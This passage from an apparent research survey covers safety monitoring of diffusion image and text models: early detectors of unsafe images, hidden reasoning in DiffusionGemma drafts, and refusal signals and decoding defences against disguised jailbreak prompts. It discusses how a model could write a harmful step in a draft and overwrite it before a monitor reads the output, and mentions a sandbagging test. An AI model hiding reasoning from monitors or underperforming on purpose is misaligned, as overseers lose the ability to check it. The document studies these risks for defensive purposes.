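The 8% false-alarm rate may be an overestimate for ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues drew their prompts from a collection focused on toxic content, so even the safe images may have been unusually hard to judge. They also told the model that labelled the training data to call an image unsafe "if any reasonable doubt exists", which could make the detector flag more safe images. However, they propose checking several steps and acting on the highest score, which would raise more false alarms than a single check.

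With the same recall and 1% unsafe requests, most of the stopped images would be unsafe only if the false-alarm rate fell below 0.9%. The share of unsafe requests may be even lower among ordinary users. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the classifier labeled only about 1% of images from safe prompts as unsafe, and the researchers attributed those labels to classifier errors.

### Stopping an image or checking it more closely

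Because checking the draft raises so many false alarms, it is better to use a flag to trigger a closer check than to stop the image. In the 1% example, the operator could let all 8,804 flagged images finish and pass them to a person or a large vision-language model. If this closer check caught 95% of the unsafe images passed to it and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the operator would withhold 840 unsafe images and 79 harmless ones. About 91% of the withheld images would then be unsafe, compared with 10% if the operator stopped every flagged image. The real figure would probably be lower, because different classifiers often make mistakes on the same images.

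This arrangement no longer saves steps, but the slow check only has to examine about 9% of the images. Some monitors for text models use two stages for the same reason. The draft check would still miss 116 of the 1,000 unsafe images, so the operator would also need to run a fast classifier on every finished image.

An operator could save steps by stopping only the generations with the highest scores and sending the less certain ones to a closer check. FlowGuard's published results use a single threshold, so they don't show how many unsafe images a higher one would catch.

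### Time and memory

Li and colleagues timed image generation on a consumer graphics card, both when it ran to the end and when CSTI stopped it at 30% progress.

| Generator | Full run | Stopped run | Time saved | Peak memory, full run | Peak memory, stopped run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 s | 0.8 s | 71% | 3.5 GiB | 2.1 GiB |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 s | 0.7 s | 70% | 3.5 GiB | 2.1 GiB |
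| SDXL | 6.6 s | 1.9 s | 72% | 18.5 GiB | 7.1 GiB |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 s | 8.2 s | 61% | 12.1 GiB | 12.1 GiB |
| Z-Image | 62.4 s | 23.5 s | 62% | 12.5 GiB | 12.5 GiB |

Monitoring added at most 0.01 GiB to peak memory. The peaks were lower for the first three generators partly because a stopped run never reaches the final decoding. Operators still need machines with as much memory, because most requests run to the end.

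The time savings likewise apply only to stopped runs. Alibaba's *InGuard* skips 50–56% of the steps when it intercepts an image, but the paper says these figures don't show that it reduces average computation or waiting time.

FlowGuard's reported savings are relative to another way of viewing a draft, not to checking the finished image. Its simple map from latents to pictures took 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the usual decoder, and cut peak memory by more than 97%. The 8.1 seconds probably cover many decodings, since Li and colleagues needed only 2.4 seconds to generate and decode an entire image with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Han and Lee also trained their safety probe to avoid repeated decoding, as well as calls to an outside moderation service. A check on the finished image needs no extra decoding, because the operator has to decode the image for the user anyway.

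Classifying finished images also takes fairly little computing time. Friedrich and colleagues used about 142 hours on a single graphics processor to generate roughly a million images, and about 44 hours to run four safety classifiers on them. Each image took about half a second to generate, and each classifier added about 0.04 seconds, or 8% of the generation time. Their generator was small and its images were only 512 pixels wide. The generators in the Alibaba study took 5 to 28 seconds per image on a different processor, so a classifier would probably add a smaller percentage to their generation time.

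A draft check meant only to save computation therefore has to be very fast to be worthwhile. If 1% of requests are unsafe and the operator also checks every finished image, correctly stopping unsafe images early saves more time than the draft check uses only if the check takes less than about 0.5% of the time needed for a full generation. CSTI might be that fast because it reads activations that the generator computes anyway. Dropping the check on finished images would save more time, but FlowGuard would then let about 12% of unsafe images through.

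### Whole systems and deployed services

Alibaba's team also compared complete safety systems on five generators. A conventional system, with a prompt filter and a classifier for finished images, let unsafe images through on 1.2–3.0% of requests, and InGuard did so on 1.2–2.1%. The systems differed mainly on harmless requests. The conventional system blocked 9–11% of them, whereas InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 3–5%.

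The comparison doesn't show which part of InGuard made the difference. Better handling of prompts is a likely cause, since InGuard's prompt classifier raises fewer false alarms and the system edits many risky prompts instead of refusing them.

The research offers very little evidence from deployed services. *FlowGuard* describes classifiers for finished images as the most widely used safety check. The studies of IGD, FlowGuard, InGuard and CSTI all report tests with benchmark prompts on openly available generators, and none gives figures from live traffic. *InGuard* comes from Alibaba, which develops image generators, but the paper doesn't say whether the company uses the system in its own products. The 1% in the example above is therefore an assumption. Operators could replace it with a real figure by publishing how many of their requests lead to unsafe images. They could also publish how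 often their checks stop harmless ones, and neither figure would reveal how the checks work.

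## Case studies of text diffusion: what the unfinished text contains

A text diffusion model's draft already consists of words, so an overseer can read it without decoding a latent or filtering out noise. But the words may show only part of the computation. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a June 2026 paper by Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They studied the company's own DiffusionGemma, which refines canvases of 256 tokens, and distinguished between reading the model's intermediate states and understanding how it gets from those states to its output. They found good evidence that people can read the states, but only partly explained the process.

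### What passes from one step to the next

At each step, DiffusionGemma computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 262,000, separately for each position on the canvas. Besides the tokens on the canvas, the next step receives a vector for each position $i$, computed from these probabilities:

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position, and $e_v$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The vector is an average of embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector lies between the two embeddings, slightly closer to "cat". A small network processes the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

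The vectors matter most where the model was too uncertain to keep a token. The canvas may show a random word there, such as "teapot", while the next step still receives the mixture of "cat" and "dog". Someone reading only the canvas would think the model had no prediction for that position.

### Opaque serial depth

Engels and colleagues used opaque serial depth to measure how much hidden reasoning could take place. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. To find it, researchers write out the whole computation as a circuit of elementary operations, mark every result that people can read, and look for the longest path that avoids the marked results.

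The measure counts only operations that must happen one after another. A larger model can do more operations at once, but that doesn't help when each step of a calculation needs the previous result. In a left-to-right language model, a long calculation of this kind has to pass through written tokens, because one pass through the layers has too few sequential operations. In DiffusionGemma, it could run through all the denoising steps of a canvas before any finished text exists.

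The comparison model is Gemma 4 26B A4B, the left-to-right model that Google retrained to make DiffusionGemma.

| Model | In-between states | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The ratio of 28.6 is for a canvas that takes the maximum of 48 steps. DiffusionGemma stops earlier when its predictions are confident and no longer changing, usually after 12 to 16 steps, which would lower the ratio to roughly 7 to 10. The depths are also rough, because they come from a program that analyses the model's code. The program gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a depth of 13,750, which is lower than its figure for the 26B model, at least partly because the 26B model sorts tokens to save time and the program counts the sorting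 as reasoning.

The ratio is either 28.6 or 1.1, depending only on whether the in-between states count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such decisions that developers can apply before training, using only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't affect the result. Engels and colleagues instead tested the trained DiffusionGemma. Their evidence about that model is more direct but could become outdated. They warn that extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results might make a future model's vectors much harder to read.

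### Reducing the vectors to a few words

If the vectors carried hidden reasoning, removing most of their content should harm the model's performance. At every step and position, Engels and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary before computing the vector. They tested the model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It matched the normal model's performance when they kept only the eight most likely tokens. It also did so when they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03, which means at most 33 tokens per position and often just one.

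The reduced vectors still contain more than a list of words, because they keep the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens. In principle, a model could store information in whether "cat" has a probability of 0.61 or 0.64. The benchmark scores are also averages, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the reduction fails on particular problems.

The surviving tokens could still be a private code instead of ordinary words. To check, the team generated responses to 800 real user prompts, using all 48 steps, and compared the tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away. They also counted it if it was close in meaning to one of those final tokens, defined as being among its 50 nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings.

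With the probability threshold, this explained over 85% of the tokens even at the first steps. Keeping the top eight tokens instead left many more unexplained, particularly late in generation, when one token usually has nearly all the probability and the other seven are arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry information.

The matching rule is lenient. A token can match any of 21 positions, each with up to 51 acceptable tokens, so common words and punctuation would often match by chance. Engels and colleagues don't report how many tokens would match an unrelated response, so it's unclear how much of the 85% is due to chance. The comparison also requires the finished text, which a monitor doesn't have while the model is generating. Still, the result suggests that most of the in-between tokens are early guesses at the final wording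 rather than a separate line of thought.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites these findings as evidence that the vectors map to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". This goes further than the study, in which Engels and colleagues use that term to mean understanding the process. They consider this harder in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones, and they describe even their argument about readable states as "not airtight".

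### Five generations, step by step

Engels and colleagues built a viewer that shows the model's most likely tokens at every step and used it to examine individual generations. They chose these generations because they were interesting, so the examples show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

**Length.** The team asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single step, the model predicted padding, the filler that follows the end of a response, with nearly 100% probability at every position beyond 55. The finished response had 50 tokens. The padding probabilities also give a numerical estimate. If $q_i$ is the probability that position $i$ contains padding, then $1-q_i$ is the probability that the response is still going at that point, so the expected length is

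$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1-q_i)$$

When the team varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate was close after one step and almost exact two steps later. An overseer can therefore learn how long a response will be while most of its words are still uncertain. But the prompt specified the number of sentences, so it's unclear how well this works for open-ended requests.

**Code.** When asked for a Python function, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments that come before the loop. Engels and colleagues saw the model write the skeleton first in many programming tasks. An overseer could see a program's method before its supporting details, much as an image's layout appears before its texture.

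The independent study *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma first kept each token in 600 generations. The model tended to keep tokens from left to right for mathematics, programming, factual questions and open-ended requests, with rank correlations between position and time of 0.43 to 0.60. For structured data in JSON, the correlation was close to zero. The order of tokens within a step is unknown. In the mathematics and programming tasks, the model kept an average of 20 to 26 new tokens per step, so a whole sentence could appear between one draft and the next.

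**A revised answer.** The team asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. A left-to-right model would have to commit to a number before writing any reasoning. At step 4, DiffusionGemma's most likely answer was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further down the text, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and its answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence.

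Engels and colleagues describe 9 as a mistake, but it is the correct count if 400 is included. The example still shows that text further down the canvas can change text further up. The answer changed while the reasoning was forming, although in the finished response the reasoning seems to explain an answer the model had already reached.

In other cases, the model settled on a wrong answer and the words around it before the reasoning was complete, and never corrected the answer. This was common when a correction would have shifted all the following words by one position.

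**A mixture of two sentences.** One step earlier in the same generation, at step 3, the model's predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the sentence, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. A two-digit answer takes up an extra position, which shifts the rest of the text. The most likely two-digit answer was 12. By step 4, the two-digit version had almost disappeared.

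A single word can also spread across several positions. In a function that checks for balanced brackets, the word "bracket" was a likely candidate at many neighbouring positions before it settled at a few. This makes an early draft easier to search for words than to read as a sentence. A monitor could detect that "bracket" will appear, but not what the text around it will mean.

The two versions of the sentence differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues looked for cases where the model held two sentences with clearly different meanings, but found no convincing evidence of any. If a future model did this, an overseer would see the competing words at each position but might struggle to tell which belonged together.

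In the last example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In a successful generation, it first wrote the digit 3, worked out the following terms, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". The digit therefore appears only in the unfinished text.

This is the clearest case of a draft that contains reasoning missing from the final text. Engels and colleagues call the digit causally necessary, but they infer this from the order of events. To confirm it, they would need to block the digit 3 from both the canvas and the vectors and check whether the later terms become incorrect. The replacement also sometimes failed, leaving "Gold" as only the second or third most likely token.

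A hidden digit in a puzzle is harmless, but a model could use the same mechanism to write down a step it needs for a harmful plan and overwrite it before the canvas is finished. Nothing in the study suggests that DiffusionGemma does this. A monitor could guard against it by reading the drafts as well as the finished text. With 12 steps for each canvas, the monitor would have to read about 3,000 tokens for every 256 in the response, and more if it also checked the less likely tokens.

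### Monitoring the finished text

Most monitors read only the finished reasoning and answer. To find out whether diffusion makes such monitoring harder, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through tests that Melody Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a question, and if the hint changes the model's answer, a monitor has to detect its influence from the text. In others, the model has to solve a problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.

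The two models were similarly easy to monitor, but the comparison covers only six of the twelve available tests. It leaves out five in which at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the question, including a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms when threatened with deletion. It also leaves out a test for deception about a missing chart, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved and there was nothing to detect. The result is therefore mostly about hints and theorems, not about models that are trying to hide something.

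The responses in these tests also ran over many canvases. DiffusionGemma finishes each canvas before starting the next, so its reasoning across canvases is as sequential as an ordinary model's. The unusual behaviour in the case studies happens within a canvas, and the tests provide little information about that. Engels and colleagues think reasoning within a single canvas may be much harder to monitor. A future model with a larger canvas could fit a complex argument into a single canvas.

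DiffusionGemma might, however, have done better if its reasoning had been as long as Gemma 4's. Its reasoning was shorter on every test, and Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. The brevity may come from the final stage of training, which combined reinforcement learning with practice at using fewer steps. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says this stage almost halved the length of the model's responses.

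That stage also raised the number of tokens produced per pass from 5 to nearly 20. A full canvas that would have needed about 50 passes now needs about 13, which leaves less room for hidden computation but also gives an overseer fewer drafts to inspect. Short answers produce even fewer drafts; Asaria and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma answered simple factual questions in 3.3 steps on average. Because the number of steps isn't fixed in advance, an overseer can't tell at step 4 whether the canvas is almost finished or only a tenth complete.

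### Answers that appear halfway

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how early correct answers appear in LLaDA, the text diffusion model that starts from masks. They recorded the first step at which the model's most likely tokens matched the correct answer. Up to 97% of school mathematics problems and 99% of multiple-choice questions reached this point within half the steps.

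Those figures are for random remasking, in which chance determines which predictions the model keeps at each step. In LLaDA's usual procedure, the model keeps its most confident predictions. The results for the mathematics problems were very different:

| Procedure | Correct answer seen by 25% progress | By 50% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most confident tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
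| Keep random tokens | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The two procedures also divided the text differently. With confident tokens, the model worked through eight blocks of 32 tokens in order, so at the halfway point it had not started on the last four blocks, where the answer to a worked problem normally appears. With random tokens, it could fill any of the 256 positions from the start. Some of the gap between 24% and 97% may therefore come from the use of blocks.

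Adding "Answer:" reserves a place for the result, so an overseer can ask for a preliminary answer at any time. The large increase suggests that the model could often produce the answer well before it normally would. But the added text also changes the generation, so the result may not show what would have happened without it.

All of these percentages leave out generations that ended with a wrong answer. They show how early the correct answer tends to appear when the final answer is correct, whereas monitoring depends on how often an early answer turns out to be the final one. Counting the first match also includes lucky guesses, because a model that keeps switching between answers on a four-option question will soon hit the correct letter. However, Li and colleagues observed that answer tokens changed much less often than the surrounding reasoning and tended to settle earlier.

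### A plan or a guess

An early answer could be a plan that later steps build on, or a guess that they may overwrite. The difference matters to an overseer because a plan gives advance notice of the rest of the text, and changing it should change what follows. A guess may reflect only what answers to such questions usually look like. In the square-number example, the successive answers 12, 9 and 8 look like guesses that improved as the reasoning developed. The digit 3 in the number sequence looks more like part of a plan, because the later terms seem to depend on it.

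If early answers were reliable, stopping as soon as they appeared would do no harm. Li and colleagues built a method called Prophet on this idea. It measures the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens at each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, Prophet fills in all the remaining text at once. They report up to 3.4 times fewer steps with almost no loss of quality.

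*Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. When Prophet was run on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 68.6% with a text diffusion model called Dream-7B, and from 74.5% to 64.4% with LLaDA. Kohut and colleagues were comparing Prophet with their own method, and details of the set-up could explain part of the disagreement. But in their tests, many answers that looked settled were still wrong and would have improved. *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that earlier methods of this type break down on long texts. Its alternative, which waits for confidence across the whole response rather than just the answer, kept 99.8–100% of the original quality with about a quarter of the steps.

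Kohut and colleagues also worked out how often a confident token should change. Suppose the most likely token is at least $\tau$ times as probable as the runner-up. In a contest between the two, the runner-up's share is then at most $1/(1+\tau)$, and it must reach one half to overtake. If the model's probabilities are accurate, new context is as likely to help as to hurt on average, so the share behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches one half is at most its current value divided by one half:

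$$P(\text{runner-up overtakes}) \le \frac{2}{1+\tau}$$

With $\tau = 90$, the limit is about 2.2% for each token, provided that one of the two leading tokens is the right one. In a text of 256 tokens, that allows for up to 5.6 such changes, and a single changed token can alter the meaning. In practice, Kohut and colleagues lowered the threshold from 90 as the neighbouring positions filled up, to as little as 1 for a token surrounded by finished text. They got the same final answer as the full procedure on 87.4% of 500 problems.

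The limit also depends on accurate probabilities. Even with very strict thresholds, some errors remained at points where the reasoning could go either way, such as when the model assigned a high probability to "×2" but "/2" was correct. Full-length generations contained the same kinds of error, so more steps would not necessarily have fixed them.

DiffusionGemma's confidence is likewise informative only for some tasks. Asaria and colleagues tested whether low uncertainty when the model kept its tokens predicted a correct response. On school mathematics, the AUROC was 0.75, and all the answers in the most confident third were correct. On factual questions, it was 0.47, no better than guessing. Both results come from only 20 questions with five attempts each, and just nine of the factual answers were wrong, so they are imprecise. A simple explanation that fits them is that the model's confidence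 in a mathematics answer grows as it completes the working, whereas its confidence in a false memory can be high from the start.

Even kept tokens were not final. In the same 600 generations, the model turned a token it had kept back into noise 4,524 times, and only 220 generations had no such reversals. This count doesn't measure how often a different word replaced the original.

An early answer can also be correct for reasons that the written reasoning doesn't mention. Engels and colleagues suggest that a model that settles on an answer in one step, then takes many more to write a convincing explanation, probably used a shallower method than the explanation describes. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) describes answers that stabilise before their explanations do, in text diffusion models that also process images. A left-to-right model's transcript can't show whether the answer settled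 first, because the order of writing is fixed. In this respect, a record of the drafts could make a text diffusion model easier to monitor than a left-to-right one.

The order in which words appear doesn't by itself show whether the explanation influenced the answer. Researchers could test this by replacing the early answer with a different number in both the canvas and the vectors, then letting the model continue. If the reasoning changes to support the new number, the early answer was acting as a plan. If the reasoning stays the same and the original answer returns, the early answer was a guess that the reasoning can correct.

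### Probing for correctness

A model's activations might separate good guesses from bad ones better than its stated probabilities do. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes on activations from seven points in 128-step generations to predict whether the finished output of LLaDA or Dream-7B would be correct. The next table gives the AUROC ranges for both models, along with the result for a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, when it had processed only the prompt.

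| Task | Start, all tokens masked | Best during generation | Left-to-right model, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in JSON format | 0.78–0.80 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.74 |
| School mathematics | 0.67–0.71 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69 |
| Short programs | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.76 |
| Science questions | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.67 |

The probes did better than chance before the models had generated any text. But the left-to-right model's probe predicted the diffusion models' success almost as well from the prompt alone, so the early signal mostly reflects how hard the question is. Detectors of unsafe images have the same problem, since they can score well by picking up traces of the prompt in the draft. The gain during generation, about 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, programming and science, is better evidence that the drafts contain something new.

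Chiu and Liu also ran the test with the prompt held constant. For each JSON task, they used the probe after one step to choose the most promising of five generations, but this didn't improve the results. The test came too early to be informative, because both models start from an identical row of masks, and after one step the five generations had had little chance to differ. Repeating the test halfway through generation would show whether the probe can distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task.

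Other controls support the later signal. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.53–0.58. The real probes also outperformed predictions based on the models' uncertainty in every case, by 0.10 on average. The probes could have relied on output length, since similar probes predicted whether a response would be long or short with an AUROC of up to 0.99. When Chiu and Liu compared only responses of similar length, the scores for correctness fell by at most 0.09.

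These probes predict whether an answer will be right, but not what it will say. They also need adjusting as generation proceeds. For JSON tasks, the most informative layer of Dream-7B moved from the upper part of the network to near the bottom within 32 steps. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that the activations of text diffusion models accurately encode how far generation has progressed, so a single probe for all steps could learn to detect progress instead of content. This is another reason to train a separate probe for each step, as Chiu and Liu did. Researchers have also begun to probe for harmful requests and refusals, which is more directly relevant to safety.

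### From word classes to words

*Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a text model whose drafts can contain a coarse version of the text, much like the small, blurred picture that a next-scale image model produces. Drafts from the models discussed so far contain only finished words, masks and noise. The new model groups words with related meanings into classes, and it replaces each mask with a class, then the class with a word. A draft might read "the [profession] picked up the [tool]" before it becomes "the surgeon picked up the scalpel". Different positions can be at different stages, so easy words may be finished while harder ones are still masks.

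To create the classes, a program groups the word embeddings of an existing language model. Training then noises a text by turning words into their classes and classes into masks. At a masked position, the network only has to get the class right, and at a position that shows a class, it only has to choose among that class's words. The probability of a word is therefore the product of two parts:

$$P(\text{word}) = P(\text{class}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{class})$$

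This is the same split between coarse content and detail found in images. In the basic version, each word must come from the class already shown, so the class reliably limits which words can appear in the final text. An overseer who sees "[weapon]" knows that the final word will name a weapon, but not which one.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that can recover from a wrong class. During training, they sometimes replaced a word with an incorrect class, so the network learned to find the right word from the surrounding text. The generated text scored about 60% better than the comparison models' text on a measure of how well another language model can predict it. The ability to recover has a drawback for oversight, because the final word may not belong to the class in the draft.

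The classes are meant to improve the text rather than inform a reader, so they may leave out what an overseer most needs to know. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in similar contexts. If "allow" and "forbid" fell into the same class, the draft would show that a sentence is about permission but not whether the sentence grants or refuses it.

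## Safety experiments on text diffusion: early warning and correction

When a text diffusion model receives a harmful request, its early drafts may show whether it will refuse. Researchers have tested this on two openly available model families, LLaDA and Dream, with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Both replace masks with words, and in these experiments they normally don't change a token once they have kept it. The test prompts are either openly harmful or disguised to get past a model's safety training.

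### Refusals start in the first steps

Refusals are easy to recognise because models word them uniformly. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that 97% of LLaDA's safe responses to one collection of harmful prompts followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". In both LLaDA and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the most likely token within the first 8% of the steps and the first 8% of the positions.

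A diffusion model can produce a refusal early in the generation process without placing it early in the text, so Wang and colleagues could test timing and position separately. They placed a refusal sentence at various points in an otherwise empty response and had base models, which have had no safety training, fill in the rest. Another language model then judged whether the result was unsafe.

| Position of the refusal sentence | Unsafe responses, LLaDA base model | Unsafe responses, Dream base model |
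|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 86% | 66% |
| Start of the response | 8% | 11% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 17% | 25% |
| 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 50% | 35% | 49% |
| 75% | 42% | 60% |

Even a refusal inserted three quarters of the way through the response halved LLaDA's unsafe responses, although it made little difference to Dream's. The experiment did not include a neutral sentence for comparison, so some of the effect could come from interrupting the response with any fixed text.

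To test timing directly, the same team let generation run normally up to a chosen step, then fixed a refusal word in place wherever it was the most likely token. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but after step 8 it had little effect. Some of that decline may have occurred because a refusal word was the most likely token less often at later steps, which would have left fewer generations to change.

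Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, also found that safety training mainly affects the first steps. They had a safety-trained LLaDA and its base version predict the same harmful responses as more and more of the text was filled in. At each step they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

$$D = \sum_v q_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\ln\frac{q_{\text{trained}}(v)}{q_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

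Here $q(v)$ is the probability a model gives to token $v$, and $D$ is zero if the two models agree completely. Across 150 harmful prompts, $D$ was large in the first steps and then fell quickly, regardless of the order in which the models filled the positions. An overseer who starts reading halfway through may therefore miss the clearest signs of a refusal.

### Refusals that fade

Unsafe responses often contain the beginnings of a refusal too. Wang and colleagues compiled a list $R$ of words that safety training makes more likely after harmful prompts, and added up their probabilities at each position $i$ and step $t$:

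$$m_i(t) = \sum_{v \in R} p_{i,t}(v)$$

They then compared harmful prompts that ended in a safe response with ones that ended in an unsafe response.

| First 16 positions of the response | LLaDA, safe | LLaDA, unsafe | Dream, safe | Dream, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed word was the most likely token at some point | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| The model kept a listed word | 98% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
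| Average length of the longest unbroken signal | 21.3 steps | 7.4 steps | 18.8 steps | 4.9 steps |

The 98% and 96% probably overstate how often a refusal was forming. LLaDA's list includes "but", "information" and "provide", and Dream's includes "really". The team removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but their harmless prompts were all programming tasks, where such words are rarer than in ordinary prose. A monitor that raised an alarm at every listed word would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

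The signal's duration is more informative. All the prompts in this comparison were harmful, so the difference between 21 steps and 7 reflects more than whether the request was harmful. Some of the difference may still come from the prompts, since the safe and unsafe responses mostly answered different prompts. The study also reports only averages, which don't show how often a monitor would be right about a single response.

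Wang and colleagues used the signal to change the outcome. Their decoding rule needs no training and applies only to the first eight steps and the first eight positions. It fixes the most likely refusal word in place if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- The refusal words together have a probability of at least 0.6% for LLaDA, or 0.2% for Dream.
- That total exceeds the probability of words such as "sure" and "certainly" by at least 0.1 percentage points.
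- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

These thresholds are low, so the rule can keep a refusal that the model would otherwise almost certainly have dropped. It fixes at most two words per response.

| Harmful prompts | LLaDA, usual decoding | LLaDA, with the rule | Dream, usual decoding | Dream, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
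| StrongREJECT, disguised | 8.6% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench, disguised | 8.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| HarmBench, disguised | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |

The share of unsafe responses fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but most of the unsafe responses to the hardest prompts for LLaDA remained. JailbreakBench has only 100 prompts, so a drop from 8% to 6% means two fewer unsafe responses. Two people checked those responses by hand and found larger drops, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%.

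Small samples also make it hard to say how long the rule should stay active. Extending it from 8 steps to 16 or 64 brought the figure back up to 8%, the same as with no rule. But the longer versions make every correction the 8-step version makes, so chance may explain the difference.

### A warning that training builds in

Jeung and colleagues trained the generator itself to produce a clearer signal. Language models have a special end token, which marks the end of a response and fills any unused space after it. The training program masks random parts of a response and sets the correct prediction for each masked position $j$ to

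$$y_j^{*} = \begin{cases}\text{end token} & \text{if the response is harmful}\\ y_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y_j$ is the original token. Because the masks fall anywhere in the response, the model learns to predict the end token at any position and any stage of generation. The safe examples include harmless answers to harmful-looking prompts, so the model can't succeed just by ending every response to such a prompt.

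Across five kinds of test, most of which used disguised prompts, the average share of harmful responses fell from 60% to 7% for LLaDA, from 58% to 9% for the newer LLaDA-1.5, and from 40% to 3% for Dream. General knowledge scores fell by less than one point in LLaDA and Dream and rose slightly in LLaDA-1.5. The difference from the base model, measured by $D$, now stayed large in later steps.

The probability of the end token can also serve as a warning. Jeung and colleagues measured it at the leftmost position after the first step and stopped generation if it exceeded a threshold. Later positions would be misleading because a short harmless reply such as "okay" also fills most of the canvas with end tokens.

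With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 rejected 520 harmful prompts six times faster. It also rejected 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raised the speed-up to 19.3 times but also caused somewhat more false rejections.

The speed-ups also indicate what share of harmful prompts the check caught. Suppose it stops generation after one step for a share $r$ of these prompts, and the rest run for all $N$ steps. The average time then falls to a fraction $r/N + (1-r)$ of the original. So $r$ must be at least 83% for a sixfold speed-up and at least about 95% for a 19.3-fold speed-up.

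This warning comes before the model has generated any text, so every attempt at the same prompt gets the same score. The labels in the training data describe responses, but at this step the score can only reflect the prompt.

The end-token probability can also change at later steps, depending on what the draft contains. In one example, a disguised prompt asked for a fantasy story, and this probability was low at first. It rose sharply once the text turned towards the harmful request, and the model filled the rest of the response with end tokens.

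### Hesitation as a sign of a hard case

A monitor can also read the activations of an unmodified model. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using activations averaged over the whole sequence, including the prompt. The study applied the probe at every step and looked for signs that the probe was about to make a mistake.

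The best sign was hesitation. At each step $s$, the probe gives a score $d_s$, which is positive for one verdict and negative for the other. If the score is within a small margin $\tau$ of zero, that step counts as a hesitation. The total over all $S$ steps is

$$n_\tau = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|d_s| < \tau\,\big]$$

For example, with a margin of 0.5, the scores 2.0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 include three hesitations. When Liu and colleagues set the margin so that 30% of the generations had at least one hesitation, the probe's F1 was about 30 points lower for generations with the most hesitations than for those with none. Counting the steps at which the generator was uncertain about its tokens worked less well.

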